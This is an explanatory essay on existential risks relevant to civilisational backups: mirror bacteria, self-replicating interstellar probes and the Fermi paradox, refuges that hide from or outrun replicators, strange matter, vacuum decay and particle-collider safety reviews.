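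Researchers can study both without making a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients. This is the reverse of mirror bacteria living on natural nutrients, so it should show how well they would do. Scientists can also test which predators and immune defences depend on handedness. If most do not, the warning would be much weaker.

Some people worry more about the effect of the warning. One of the technical report's authors told Stanford (2024) that the report could add to fear of biotechnology, but he still thought an open discussion was necessary. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argues in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger.

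#### How soon, and what have people decided?

In 2024 the scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and the WHO repeated this estimate in February 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. But Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that advances in synthetic biology, with help from AI, might bring the date forward. In July 2026, scientists announced SpudCell, a simplified cell of ordinary handedness that could feed, grow and replicate. This is a step towards a fully synthetic cell, which is a reason to treat the older estimates with caution.

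According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, Adamala says that virtually everyone in the small community interested in creating mirror bacteria has agreed not to. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now actively trying to make them. But a voluntary agreement can't bind newcomers, and many participants at a meeting in Paris in June 2025 thought that self-regulation would not be enough. Further meetings followed in Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore.

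International bodies have so far responded with recommendations, none of which legally prevents a laboratory from trying to create mirror cells. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating them, according to ECOticias. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders.

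Most of the proposals would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and might be useful as longer-lasting drugs. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert discussion held in January 2025, calls for a clear distinction between these molecules and anything that can copy itself. Scientists disagree more about which steps between the two to forbid.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published a strategy in 2026 to stop anyone from creating mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises their reasoning. They expect few reliable warning signs, and they think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They therefore want the United States to seek an agreement with other scientific powers, especially China, before then.

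## Could replicators go on to convert the solar system and the galaxy?

Mirror bacteria would need water and nutrients, so they would probably stay on Earth unless people carried them to other habitats. A machine that could copy itself using rock and sunlight might spread to other planets, and a settlement on Mars would then be in the same danger as a vault in Spitsbergen.

The extra growth looks small if we consider only doubling. The table starts from one tonne of replicators, and its last column uses Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds.

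| Mass to reach | Kilograms | Doublings from one tonne | Time if nothing slowed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 72 | 20 hours |
| All the planets | 2.7 × 10^27 | 81 | 23 hours |
| The Sun | 2.0 × 10^30 | 91 | 25 hours |
| The galaxy's stars, as 100 billion Suns | 2.0 × 10^41 | 127 | 35 hours |

Replicators that had converted the Earth would need only nine more doublings to match the mass of all the planets. But the times in the table are impossible, most obviously the one in the last row, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Energy and waste heat limit the pace of replication within the solar system, and travel time limits it between the stars.

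### The energy to take a planet apart

To use the whole of a planet and not just its surface, replicators would have to lift each layer away against the gravity of what remains. For a planet of mass M and radius r with the same density throughout, this takes

E = 3GM^2 / (5r),

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth, E is about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, and the planet's dense core raises the true figure by about a tenth. At Freitas's 1.75 × 10^17 watts, all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts would take 40 million years to supply that much. The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, would supply it in about a week.

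Converting the Earth in place would take about 6 × 10^32 joules at 100 MJ per kilogram, the figure Drexler thought typical. That is nearly three times the energy needed to take the planet apart. Replicators confined to the Earth's surface would therefore endanger the living world long before they endangered the planet itself. To consume planets quickly, they would first have to spread solar collectors around the Sun. Even then, taking Jupiter apart would require the Sun's entire output for about 170 years.

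### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how machines could build such collectors from the planet Mercury. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and they assumed that the machines would do what their builders intended. They used exploratory engineering, which is a way to work out what known physics allows without predicting when or whether anyone could build it. The same physical limits would apply to uncontrolled machines.

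The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch material into space, where it is made into more collectors. These send power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. They also assume that half the material is suitable for collectors and that processing it and putting it in place takes five years.

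These assumptions allow a rough check of the pace. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first array supplies 3 billion watts. Of this, 300 million watts lift 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 billion kilograms over five years. Half of that mass makes 670 square kilometres of new collectors at the plan's 3.9 kilograms per square metre. After about six rounds at this rate, the collectors would enclose the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

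The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calls exploratory engineering fun but easy to criticise. One obvious difficulty with taking Mercury apart is the waste heat. Lifting its material alone needs 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If only an additional tenth of that energy stayed on the planet as heat, and the bare surface radiated it away at 1,000 K, which most rock can withstand without melting, the job would take more than 1,300 years. The plan spends nine times as much energy on processing and losses as on lifting. If all of that became heat on the surface, the job would take about 120,000 years.

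Machines could process much of the material in orbit and build radiators far larger than the planet, so heat doesn't rule out a faster schedule. But the 31-year estimate depends on the machines getting rid of the heat. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the cooling of Mercury's core as a concern but leave it out of their calculation.

Replicators could endanger a settlement on Mars before any of them landed there, by building collectors around the Sun. The collectors would absorb visible light and emit the energy as infrared, so planets beyond them would not necessarily freeze, but crops and ordinary solar panels there would fail. The spreading disaster would then also be a common cause of loss for every settlement that depended on sunlight.

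Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, once the collectors were working, they could power the launch of a self-copying probe towards every galaxy within reach. If the probes used fusion rockets to slow down from 80% of the speed of light, the launches would take six hours of the Sun's energy. This result depends heavily on a replicator weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg justify that weight partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns. With the 500-tonne replicator that Freitas designed in 1980, the same launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's energy.

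### Travel between the stars

Replicators in one planetary system can keep doubling while material and energy last, but to spread through the galaxy they also have to travel to new material. Suppose that a probe flies five light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 50 years, and then spends 500 years building a copy, as Freitas's design would. If the number of probes doubled every 550 years, they would outnumber the galaxy's stars after 37 doublings, or about 20,000 years. But no probe could have travelled more than about 2,000 light-years in that time.

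If the probes travel at speed v, and there are ρ stars in each unit of volume, then after a time t they can have reached at most

N = (4/3) × π × ρ × (vt)^3

stars. The number grows with the cube of time, so each doubling takes 26% of the time elapsed so far. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes at least 260 years, and after 100,000 years it takes at least 26,000. Growth slows further once the probes have filled the thickness of the galaxy's disc and can spread only sideways.

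At a tenth of the speed of light, crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years takes a million years without stops. In 1975, the astrophysicist Michael Hart estimated that the crossing would take 650,000 years without stops and two million with them, according to Gizmodo. Stops add more time when the hops are short. If each stop lasts 500 years, the crossing takes 11 million years with hops of five light-years, but only 1.1 million with hops of 500 light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer long flights for this reason, and they expect two or three generations of replicators to reach nearly every star.

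Much slower probes would still spread between stars. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) simulated probes about as fast as the Voyager spacecraft, which would take roughly 100,000 years to travel three light-years. Under its own power, a single probe took about ten billion years to visit 200,000 stars, while probes that copied themselves took five to ten million years. If the copying probes also gained speed by swinging past each star, the time fell to about one million years. These times are optimistic because the model assumes that probes build their copies in flight and always know which stars the others have visited. Still, crossing the simulated region at Voyager's speed would take about six million years, so the copying probes under their own power were already close to the limit set by travel time.

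### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Eleven million years is less than half a per cent of the age of the Earth, so if anyone in the galaxy had released such probes long ago, the probes should have reached the solar system by now. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the contrast between how easily a civilisation could apparently spread and the lack of any sign that one has.

In a 1980 paper called "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a species able to communicate between the stars would have advanced computers and would eventually build a von Neumann probe. Such probes could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. The builders would pay only for the first ones, since the rest would make themselves from local material. The argument is hard to dismiss because it requires only one civilisation to send out probes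 (Centauri Dreams, 2026).

Readers soon objected to Tipler's argument in letters to *Physics Today* in 1982, which Science Frontiers summarises. They called self-reproducing machines ravenous consumers of energy and materials and warned that radiation might alter their programs. One reader observed that humans, as self-reproducing, energy-hungry machines with a taste for exploration, had already invaded the Earth. Tipler's reply, *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), divided the criticisms into technical ones and ones about how aliens would behave.

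In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman accepted that self-copying probes could spread, and argued that this is why nobody would build them. A copying error might remove whatever limited a probe's reproduction, and its descendants could then destroy the civilisation that had sent it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) reports their estimate that in 150 generations, over one to two million years, the probes would consume the galaxy, number about 10^47 and begin to consume one another.

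Probes could travel fast enough to produce 150 generations in 1.5 million years. Each generation would have 10,000 years, in which a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cover up to 1,000 light-years. Mass and energy would be harder to obtain. A galaxy of 100 billion Suns could supply only two milligrams for each of 10^47 probes, and about 98% of that would be hydrogen and helium. Taking apart a star like the Sun would also require roughly as much energy as it radiates in 30 million years. Probes powered by starlight could therefore consume the galaxy's planets, including any inhabited ones, along with its moons and asteroids, within a few million years, but not its stars.

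Sagan and Newman also assumed much faster replication than Tipler had, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out. Tipler imagined probes that made a few copies at each star and moved on. Such probes could explore every system in the galaxy and leave nearly all its matter untouched.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports that Tipler had already answered the fear of mutation in his 1980 paper. Tipler conceded the danger but replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and could design a probe so that any faulty copy would not work at all. A later section considers whether such safeguards would hold. The two sides disagreed about whether builders would take the risk and whether they would keep control of their probes, but they agreed on the point that matters most for backups,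 that an uncontrolled replicator could spread through the galaxy.

### Would copying errors free the probes or break them?

Wiley estimated the risk of mutation by comparing probes with cells. Probes would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times to visit every star, whereas the cells of one human body divide about 10^16 times in a lifetime. If probes copied themselves only as reliably as cells do, the chance of a "cancer" somewhere in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's chance of getting cancer. Wiley expects good engineering to make it many orders of magnitude smaller.

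Nicholson and Forgan think this comparison is wrong because a probe would contain complex software and many parts that each resemble a cell. If it had 100,000 parts, each as likely to go wrong as a dividing cell, the advantage would disappear. They still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

Wiley's number is also for a single mission. If about 40% of people get cancer, the risk per mission is four in a million. But Wiley's guesses about how many societies arise and how often they send out probes imply between 10,000 and 100 billion missions. With 10,000 missions, the chance of at least one runaway is about 4%, and with 100 billion it is practically certain. Risk accumulates across settlements in the same way in Ord's model. To keep the total risk under 1% with 100 billion missions, engineers would have to bring the risk per mission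 below one in ten trillion.

Errors could also stop the spread. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) compares self-replicating probes to living cells. A cell's ribosomes make the proteins of its new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation works worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Most cells are accurate enough to avoid this "error catastrophe". A probe's tools would likewise make the next probe's tools, so small faults in cutting and welding could add up even if the software never changed.

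In Kowald's simple model, each probe keeps a fraction q of its parent's ability to function, so a probe n generations later has q^n of the original ability. Copying takes longer as this ability falls, and stops when it drops below 10%. With a 5% loss per generation, q is 0.95 and copying stops after 45 generations. If the stars are five light-years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light-years from their starting point.

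Small changes in q change the limit a lot. A loss of 1% per generation allows 229 generations and a range of about 1,100 light-years, and a loss of 0.01% would let replicators cross the galaxy. Longer hops also extend the range, because fewer generations are needed to cover the same distance. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need only two or three generations, and after three generations at a 5% loss they would still have 86% of their original ability.

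Kowald accepts that an accurate enough probe is possible, but doubts that anyone would pay for it. He expects builders to care about results within their own lifetimes, at most a few thousand years, and so to prefer a quick, cheap design that eventually fails. This might be true of most explorers, but it would explain an empty galaxy only if it were true of all of them, and someone who wanted to spread a weapon would have the opposite preference. The model also assumes that every line declines at the same rate. If some copies happened to be more accurate than others, their descendants would outlast the rest.

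An error catastrophe would give little protection to settlements near the source. Wiley counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of the Earth. At the same density, there would be about 175,000 within Kowald's 225 light-years.

#### Predators and accidents

A probe might also evolve to prey on other probes, which would often be the easiest source of refined material. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that such predators could keep the total number of probes low. Wiley replied that predators starting behind an expanding wave of probes and moving no faster could not catch its front, though they could stop probes from reaching some regions.

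Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with equations that ecologists use for animals. Let X be the number of prey probes at a star and Y the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, one of his cases is

dX/dt = 0.6X(1 − X/20) − 1.333XY

dY/dt = XY − Y.

Without predators, the prey would level off at 20,000. With them, the numbers rise and fall and then settle where both rates are zero, at X = 1 and Y ≈ 0.43, which means 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at the star. Predators therefore reduce the prey by 95%. Forgan linked 500 stars so that probes could travel between them and found that large numbers of prey usually survived. He concluded that predators could not explain why no probes are visible.

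*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) is more cautious, because probe populations can keep rising and falling and the present might be a low point. In Forgan's simulations, one cycle takes about nine million years, so a century of observation covers only a tiny fraction of it. In any case, predators would be a poor defence for a settlement, because they are replicators too and arrive after the prey have begun consuming the system.

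The philosopher Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues that accidents would hold probes back. He applies a pattern from scientific publishing, where the share of authors with n papers is roughly 0.6/n^2. If survival followed the same pattern, only 0.6% of species would survive ten separate threats, and he expects similar limits for probes.

The analogy is weak for anything that can replace its losses. Ellery cites Ashworth's 2022 paper, "Self-replicating interstellar probes and runaway growth reconsidered", for the condition that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail, which means the reproduction number, R, must stay above 1. If each probe sends out two copies and 60% of them arrive and work, R is 1.2. A line that starts with one probe then dies out 44% of the time, but if the builders launch ten probes, all ten lines die out only about 0.03% of the time.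 Accidents can reliably stop the spread only if they keep R at or below 1 wherever the probes go.

### What does the quiet sky show?

Collectors around a star would absorb its light and glow in the infrared, at around 200 to 400 K. Ellery reports that several searches using data from the IRAS and ISO space telescopes found no confirmed case, although dust around young stars can look similar. No one has found a whole galaxy that glows this way either. This is reasonable evidence that replicators have not enclosed many stars nearby, but nobody on Earth would have noticed a replicator that consumed one distant planet and stopped.

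Freitas argued in 1983, in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, that the observations rule out only civilisations whose technology is "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable". Small, quiet probes could be in the solar system now.

The simplest explanation for the lack of visible replicators is that civilisations able to build them are very rare. Wiley multiplies several guesses to get between 100 and 100 billion alien probes in the solar system today, a result he calls absurd. At least one guess must be far too high, and the number of civilisations is among the least certain. Armstrong and Sandberg include other galaxies, which makes the lack of replicators harder to explain. At half the speed of light, probes launched two billion years ago could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies.

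Restraint explains the silence well only if there are few civilisations. For an even chance that all of them hold back, each must have a 79% chance of doing so if there are three civilisations, and a 99.993% chance if there are 10,000. Forgan adds that a civilisation is not a single decision-maker, and that with advanced enough technology a very small group could break a ban.

A physical obstacle would not depend on so many separate coincidences. If no machine can copy itself accurately enough between stars, that one fact would stop every civilisation, just as a shared flaw stops every pump. Kowald's version is closer to restraint, because it relies on each civilisation choosing the cheap design for economic reasons. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without an error catastrophe, so a general physical obstacle seems unlikely, although bacteria have never had to copy themselves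 after travelling through radiation for centuries.

The selection effect mentioned earlier also applies here. Nobody is left to notice a disaster that has killed everyone, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how often waves of replicators start.

The effect is weaker for observations of other places, and it depends on the wave's speed. Suppose a wave starts 10,000 light-years away and visibly converts each system it reaches. If it moves at a tenth of the speed of light, its first light arrives 90,000 years before the wave does, so anyone with a telescope in that period could see it coming. At 99% of the speed of light, the first light arrives only about 100 years ahead. Seeing no such wave is therefore fair evidence against slow waves nearby but poor evidence against very fast ones.

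The Sun's age may also be slight evidence against frequent waves. Ellery cites an estimate that 75% of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun. If waves had crossed the galaxy frequently from early on, most observers would have lived before them, around the older stars. Humans live around a younger star, but a single case is weak evidence.

The astronomer David Kipping has extended the argument to the whole universe with a model of "artificial infections" that spread between galaxies, Universe Today reports. Its three parameters are how often intelligent life arises, how fast it spreads, and when the process starts. In a model of this kind, if the infections spread quickly, they must begin rarely, because we have seen no sign of them.

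Rarity seems the most likely of these explanations, because it does not require every civilisation to behave alike and it fits the absence of both dangerous and harmless probes. But if nobody else exists to build replicators, the absence of probes is no evidence that replicators are safe or impossible to build. It is also no evidence against a replicator that kills its makers and then runs out of usable material at home. Armstrong and Sandberg note that if civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can leave their planets, the lack of any sign of them is a reason to worry about humanity's future.

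### Looking for old probes in the solar system

Searches of the solar system could test whether quiet probes have ever come here. Kowald thought that a large asteroid would suit a probe that needed metals and weak gravity. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, Vesta and Ceres, and found no sign of a probe. The bright spots on Ceres are most likely ice and salt, not machinery. But Dawn was not designed to look for probes, which could be small or buried.

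Ellery doubts that mined asteroids would be easy to recognise, because traces of mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He considers the Moon a better base for manufacturing and proposes looking there for two things. The first is unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium isotopes in the ground, left by nuclear reactors that a probe might have built from lunar material, similar to the early British Magnox design. The second is an artefact that the probe might have buried alongside asteroid material as payment for what it took, where only a technically capable species would find it. Ellery suggests that the payment could be a universal constructor, a machine able to build almost anything, including a copy of itself.

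The isotope search is the more useful proposal because it assumes only that a probe used a particular kind of reactor, while the buried gift also depends on what aliens would consider fair. Ellery runs a research centre for self-replicating machines and expects humans to build them fairly soon, so he starts out more confident than most that such probes are practical.

Finding nothing would mean little unless the search were thorough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a probe once worked on the Moon. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting the probe found nothing, that probability would fall to about 2%. If the search had only a 1% chance of detecting it, the probability would fall only to 9.9%.

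Clear traces of a self-copying probe would be more informative, because they would show that a replicator can work after crossing between stars, which nobody has demonstrated. Since the Moon and the asteroids are still here, the traces would also show that at least one replicator reached a system full of usable material and stopped.

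## Can a backup hide, outrun or hold off the spread?

If a self-copying probe reached an inhabited system and kept copying itself, the people there could try to hide from it, outrun it or fight it off. A probe that only consumes matter and energy goes wherever it can find them and endangers a backup only if the backup is in its way, but one that also searches for backups might cross empty space to reach one too small to be worth consuming.

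### Hiding between the stars

A replicator that stopped only for raw material would gain little from a 1,000-tonne archive between the stars. To slow down from a tenth of the speed of light, it must shed 4.5 × 10^14 joules of kinetic energy for each kilogram of its mass. At Drexler's 100 MJ per kilogram, that is enough energy to convert 4,500 tonnes of raw material. If the archive were on an asteroid, the replicator might consume it along with the rock.

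A searching replicator would first have to detect the archive, most likely by its heat, because all the power a site uses eventually leaves it as heat. A refuge of 1,000 people using 10 kilowatts each would give off 10 megawatts, mostly as infrared light. A mirror of one square kilometre, placed a light-year away, would collect less than one photon of that light per second.

Using less power makes a refuge much harder to find. The distance at which a telescope can detect it grows with the square root of its power, and the volume the telescope can search grows with the cube of that distance. If a refuge cuts its power to a hundredth, the searcher needs 1,000 times as many telescopes. Near the Sun there are about 270 cubic light-years for each star. If a telescope could detect the 10-megawatt refuge from one light-year away, a full search would take at least 65 telescopes per star, or 65 million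 if the refuge used only one kilowatt.

A replicator can offset this apparent advantage for the refuge by building its own telescopes. One machine becomes 65 million in 26 doublings, and if each weighed a tonne, an asteroid 400 metres across would supply the material. Each time the refuge cuts its power by another factor of a hundred, the searcher needs only ten more doublings. The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar point about hiding among comets. About a hundred billion of them circle the Sun, and he thinks predators could map and track even that many.

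An unpowered archive would cool until it was almost as cold as the space around it, and would then be very hard to find. Its launch would be harder to hide, because accelerating 1,000 tonnes to 1% of the speed of light takes as much energy as 1,000 megatons of TNT releases. People would have to launch it before anything hostile was watching, and destroy every record of its course.

A hidden site can listen to broadcasts, but answering them would reveal its location. Survivors elsewhere can't fetch anything from it unless they know where it is, and a searcher might then learn the location from them. The site is therefore useful mainly if everyone else dies and it can restart a civilisation by itself. Its occupants or machines would also have to decide when to come out, and silence would be poor evidence of safety if the searchers could lie dormant.

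### Outrunning a pursuer

A moving refuge can escape for good only if it is at least as fast as its pursuer. Suppose that it leaves T years before the pursuer and travels at speed u, while the pursuer travels at a higher speed v. The pursuer catches it after

t = uT / (v − u) years.

The table gives the result for a lead of 100 years, with speeds as fractions of the speed of light, c.

| Speed of refuge | Speed of pursuer | Years until capture |
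|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.9c | 125 |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 1,000 |
| 0.9c | c | 900 |
| 0.99c | c | 9,900 |

These are years on Earth, counted from the pursuer's departure. Moving clocks run slow, so the people in the second row would experience only about 480 years during the 1,100 Earth years since they left.

The pursuer would probably be faster because it needs no crew or living quarters and doesn't have to slow down if it can destroy the refuge by hitting it. Reaching 0.99c takes 4.7 times as much energy per kilogram as reaching 0.9c, so a pursuer with a fifth of the refuge's mass could reach 0.99c with slightly less energy than the refuge needs to reach 0.9c. High speed has drawbacks for both, since it makes collisions with dust more violent and slowing down much harder (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*).

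Even a refuge that travels as fast as the disaster can't safely settle anywhere, because if it stops with a lead of 100 years, the disaster arrives 100 years later. One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* pictured a disaster spreading at the speed of light, with the survivors in a thin shell of settlements always moving outwards just ahead of it.

Another reader had suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could pass between them. This is a mistake, because speeds close to that of light don't simply add. Two probes that each leave Earth at 0.7c move relative to each other at

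(0.7 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94

times the speed of light. Measured from Earth, the gap between them does grow by 1.4 light-years a year. But a flash of light from one probe gains 0.3 light-years a year on the other. If it sets off when they are 14 light-years apart, it arrives 47 years later.

### How the expansion of space isolates galaxies

Over billions of years, the expansion of space can put a backup out of reach of a catastrophe that fast ships can't outrun. Gravity holds some galaxies together in groups, but the groups are moving apart, and the expansion is accelerating. Eventually the gap between two groups grows so fast that even light can't cross it.

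Ord calls the region that people on Earth could still influence the "affectable universe". It consists of everything now within 16.5 billion light-years, or about 20 billion galaxies, which is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year. A refuge beyond that limit would be safe from anything released on Earth today, but no refuge from Earth could get there.

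The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has 55 galaxies. Ord calculates that all other galaxies will be out of the group's reach in about 150 billion years, roughly 11 times the present age of the universe, and cites other estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion. He calls the time after that the "era of isolation", when a disaster in one group can no longer spread to another. Isolation begins sooner for slower disasters, in about 80 billion years for anything that travels at 2% of the speed of light.

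The expansion of the universe limits how far anything can travel, so a refuge faster than the replicator could reach galaxies that the replicator never will. A replicator that keeps travelling at half the speed of light can reach only half as far as light, or 8.25 billion light-years by today's distances. A refuge at 90% of the speed of light can reach 14.85 billion. If both set out now, 83% of the galaxies within the refuge's range would be permanently beyond the replicator's. Even if both travelled at the same speed, close to that of light, a refuge that left 100 years earlier could reach about 300 galaxies that the replicator could not. The journeys would take many billions of years, and the ships would have to speed up again occasionally because expansion slows them relative to the galaxies they pass.

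The two probes from the earlier example would also eventually lose contact. Based on Ord's distances, if both kept travelling at 0.7c, a signal sent from one after about three billion years would never reach the other.

Isolation would stop a disaster from spreading between groups of galaxies, but not within them, and the Local Group alone has hundreds of billions of stars. Isolation would also stop the surviving groups from restoring one that was destroyed.

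All of this depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. Ord explains that if the expansion stopped accelerating, light could eventually reach any number of galaxies and the isolation would never happen. When he wrote, measurements agreed with the standard model to within about 10% but did not rule out all the alternatives.

### Would attack or defence win?

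A settled system that can neither hide nor move would have to defend itself. Stone thinks that offence beats defence at the limits of technology. He notes that nuclear weapons could destroy any country on Earth within an hour, even though countries took thousands of years to build. He can't imagine a defence against a probe that studies its target and redesigns itself to defeat whatever it finds. He accepts that star systems might be easier to defend than to attack at first, and says he is very uncertain.

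The nuclear example applies less well to attacks between stars. A missile can reach another country in half an hour, while an attacker ten light-years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and its weapons need at least another ten years to arrive. One of Stone's critics argued that defenders could exploit this delay by moving unpredictably, because a distant attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area, for example with a narrow laser beam or a fast rock.

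A habitat can dodge a laser by accelerating very gently. At one millionth of a metre per second squared, it would be about 200 million kilometres off its expected course after 20 years. A laser focused by a mirror ten kilometres wide would make a spot only about 23,000 kilometres across at the habitat's distance, so the attacker would have to cover an area about 300 million times the size of the spot. Planets can't dodge this way, and dodging doesn't protect a habitat from a machine that can steer itself towards it.

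The critic relied on early detection to stop such machines. Stross's probes destroy civilisations that have only just developed technology, whereas an advanced civilisation could watch for replicators and destroy them while they were few. If defenders destroy more than half of the machines in each doubling time, the population shrinks. If they can handle at most a million machines, and the population starts from one, they have 20 doublings to act. That gives them 10,000 years if each machine takes 500 years to copy itself, but only 20 years if it takes one year.

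Early detection works only if the spread is visible. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could hide its expansion by delaying any noticeable activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer alert others. Replicators could use a simpler version, spreading quietly and attacking later. They could also multiply in uninhabited systems. If people had settled 1,000 of a million systems, the replicators could draw on the resources of the other 999,000 before attacking a defended one.

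The number of attacks would then matter, because a defence that stops 99% of attacks has a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Each failed attack would waste the energy used for the journey, but a replicator drawing resources from hundreds of thousands of systems could sustain many failures.

Defence therefore looks most plausible for a resource-rich system that detects a small outbreak nearby. It would help the backups described above much less, because a cold archive has no power for weapons and a ship travelling near the speed of light can carry little. A system that uses much of its star's energy to defend itself is also easy to find.

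Faster-than-light travel would favour the attacker even more. Stone's sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, lists it among the threats with no defence, because nobody could detect the attack coming. But nobody knows whether such travel is possible. Strange matter and vacuum decay are more useful extreme cases, because physicists have worked out how each would spread and looked for evidence that it can happen.

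### How strange matter would spread

Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would contain roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Particles with strange quarks normally decay within about a nanosecond, but some physicists have speculated that larger lumps of strange matter might weigh less than ordinary matter with the same number of quarks. If so, they would be more stable, and ordinary matter could release energy by turning into strange matter.

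*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) explains why even this would probably be harmless. A small lump, or strangelet, would most likely have a positive charge and so would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive. A disaster would generally require a negative strangelet that lasted long enough to attract and absorb a nucleus, grow, and attract the next. Most theoretical studies conclude that strangelets would decay almost at once if they existed at all.

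Strange matter would be the extreme case of a replicator that only consumes matter. It could consume anything made of ordinary matter, but it couldn't search or steer, so small size and distance would protect a backup well. If a converted Earth threw 1% of its mass into space as one-milligram fragments, an Earth-sized planet four light-years away would be in the path of about 400 million of them. An archive ten metres across at the same distance would have about one chance in 4,000 of being hit. The 1% and the one-milligram size are invented, but the difference in risk between the planet and the archive comes only from their size.

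### How vacuum decay would spread

Empty space has a state that determines how particles behave, and this state might not be the one with the lowest possible energy. If it isn't, a small region could change to a lower state and form a bubble. The wall of the bubble costs energy in proportion to its area, and the change inside releases energy in proportion to its volume. For a bubble of radius r, the total is

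E = 4πr^2 σ − (4/3)πr^3 ε,

where σ is the energy per unit area of the wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume. Below r = 2σ/ε, the wall costs more than further growth releases, so the bubble collapses. Above that size it grows by itself. The released energy pushes the wall outwards until it moves at almost the speed of light.

The bubble doesn't need material or a target to spread, so hiding from it and fighting it are both useless. A refuge could stay ahead only if it already had a lead and kept moving away at nearly the bubble's speed, or if the expansion of space carried it out of reach.

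*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* credits Piet Hut and Martin Rees with first suggesting, in their 1983 paper "How stable is our vacuum?", that something could trigger this decay artificially. They were interested in collisions between high-energy particles.

### Are particle colliders safe?

Public fears led to a formal review before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Robert Jaffe and three other physicists, examined black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets and found no reason to delay the opening.

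The main argument is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have long produced similar collisions. Ellis and colleagues applied it to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each of its two main detectors was due to observe about 10^17 proton collisions. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is about 100,000 times the LHC's whole programme. Across the visible universe, cosmic rays repeat that programme about 3 × 10^13 times every second.

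For vacuum decay, this argument holds no matter how many colliders people build. If each of 100 billion star systems had its own LHC, cosmic rays would match their combined number of collisions in about three thousandths of a second. The danger in Stone's argument would have to come from machines that create conditions found nowhere in nature.

Strangelets need a more careful argument, because the products of a cosmic ray collision keep moving fast, while those from a collider can be almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break apart before it could slow down and absorb anything. The RHIC review therefore based its argument on the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has iron in its surface. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter.

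*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that the Moon's survival rules out a high chance of disaster but not a small one. On the review's most conservative calculation, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving until now even if RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that risk would mean an expected 800,000 deaths.

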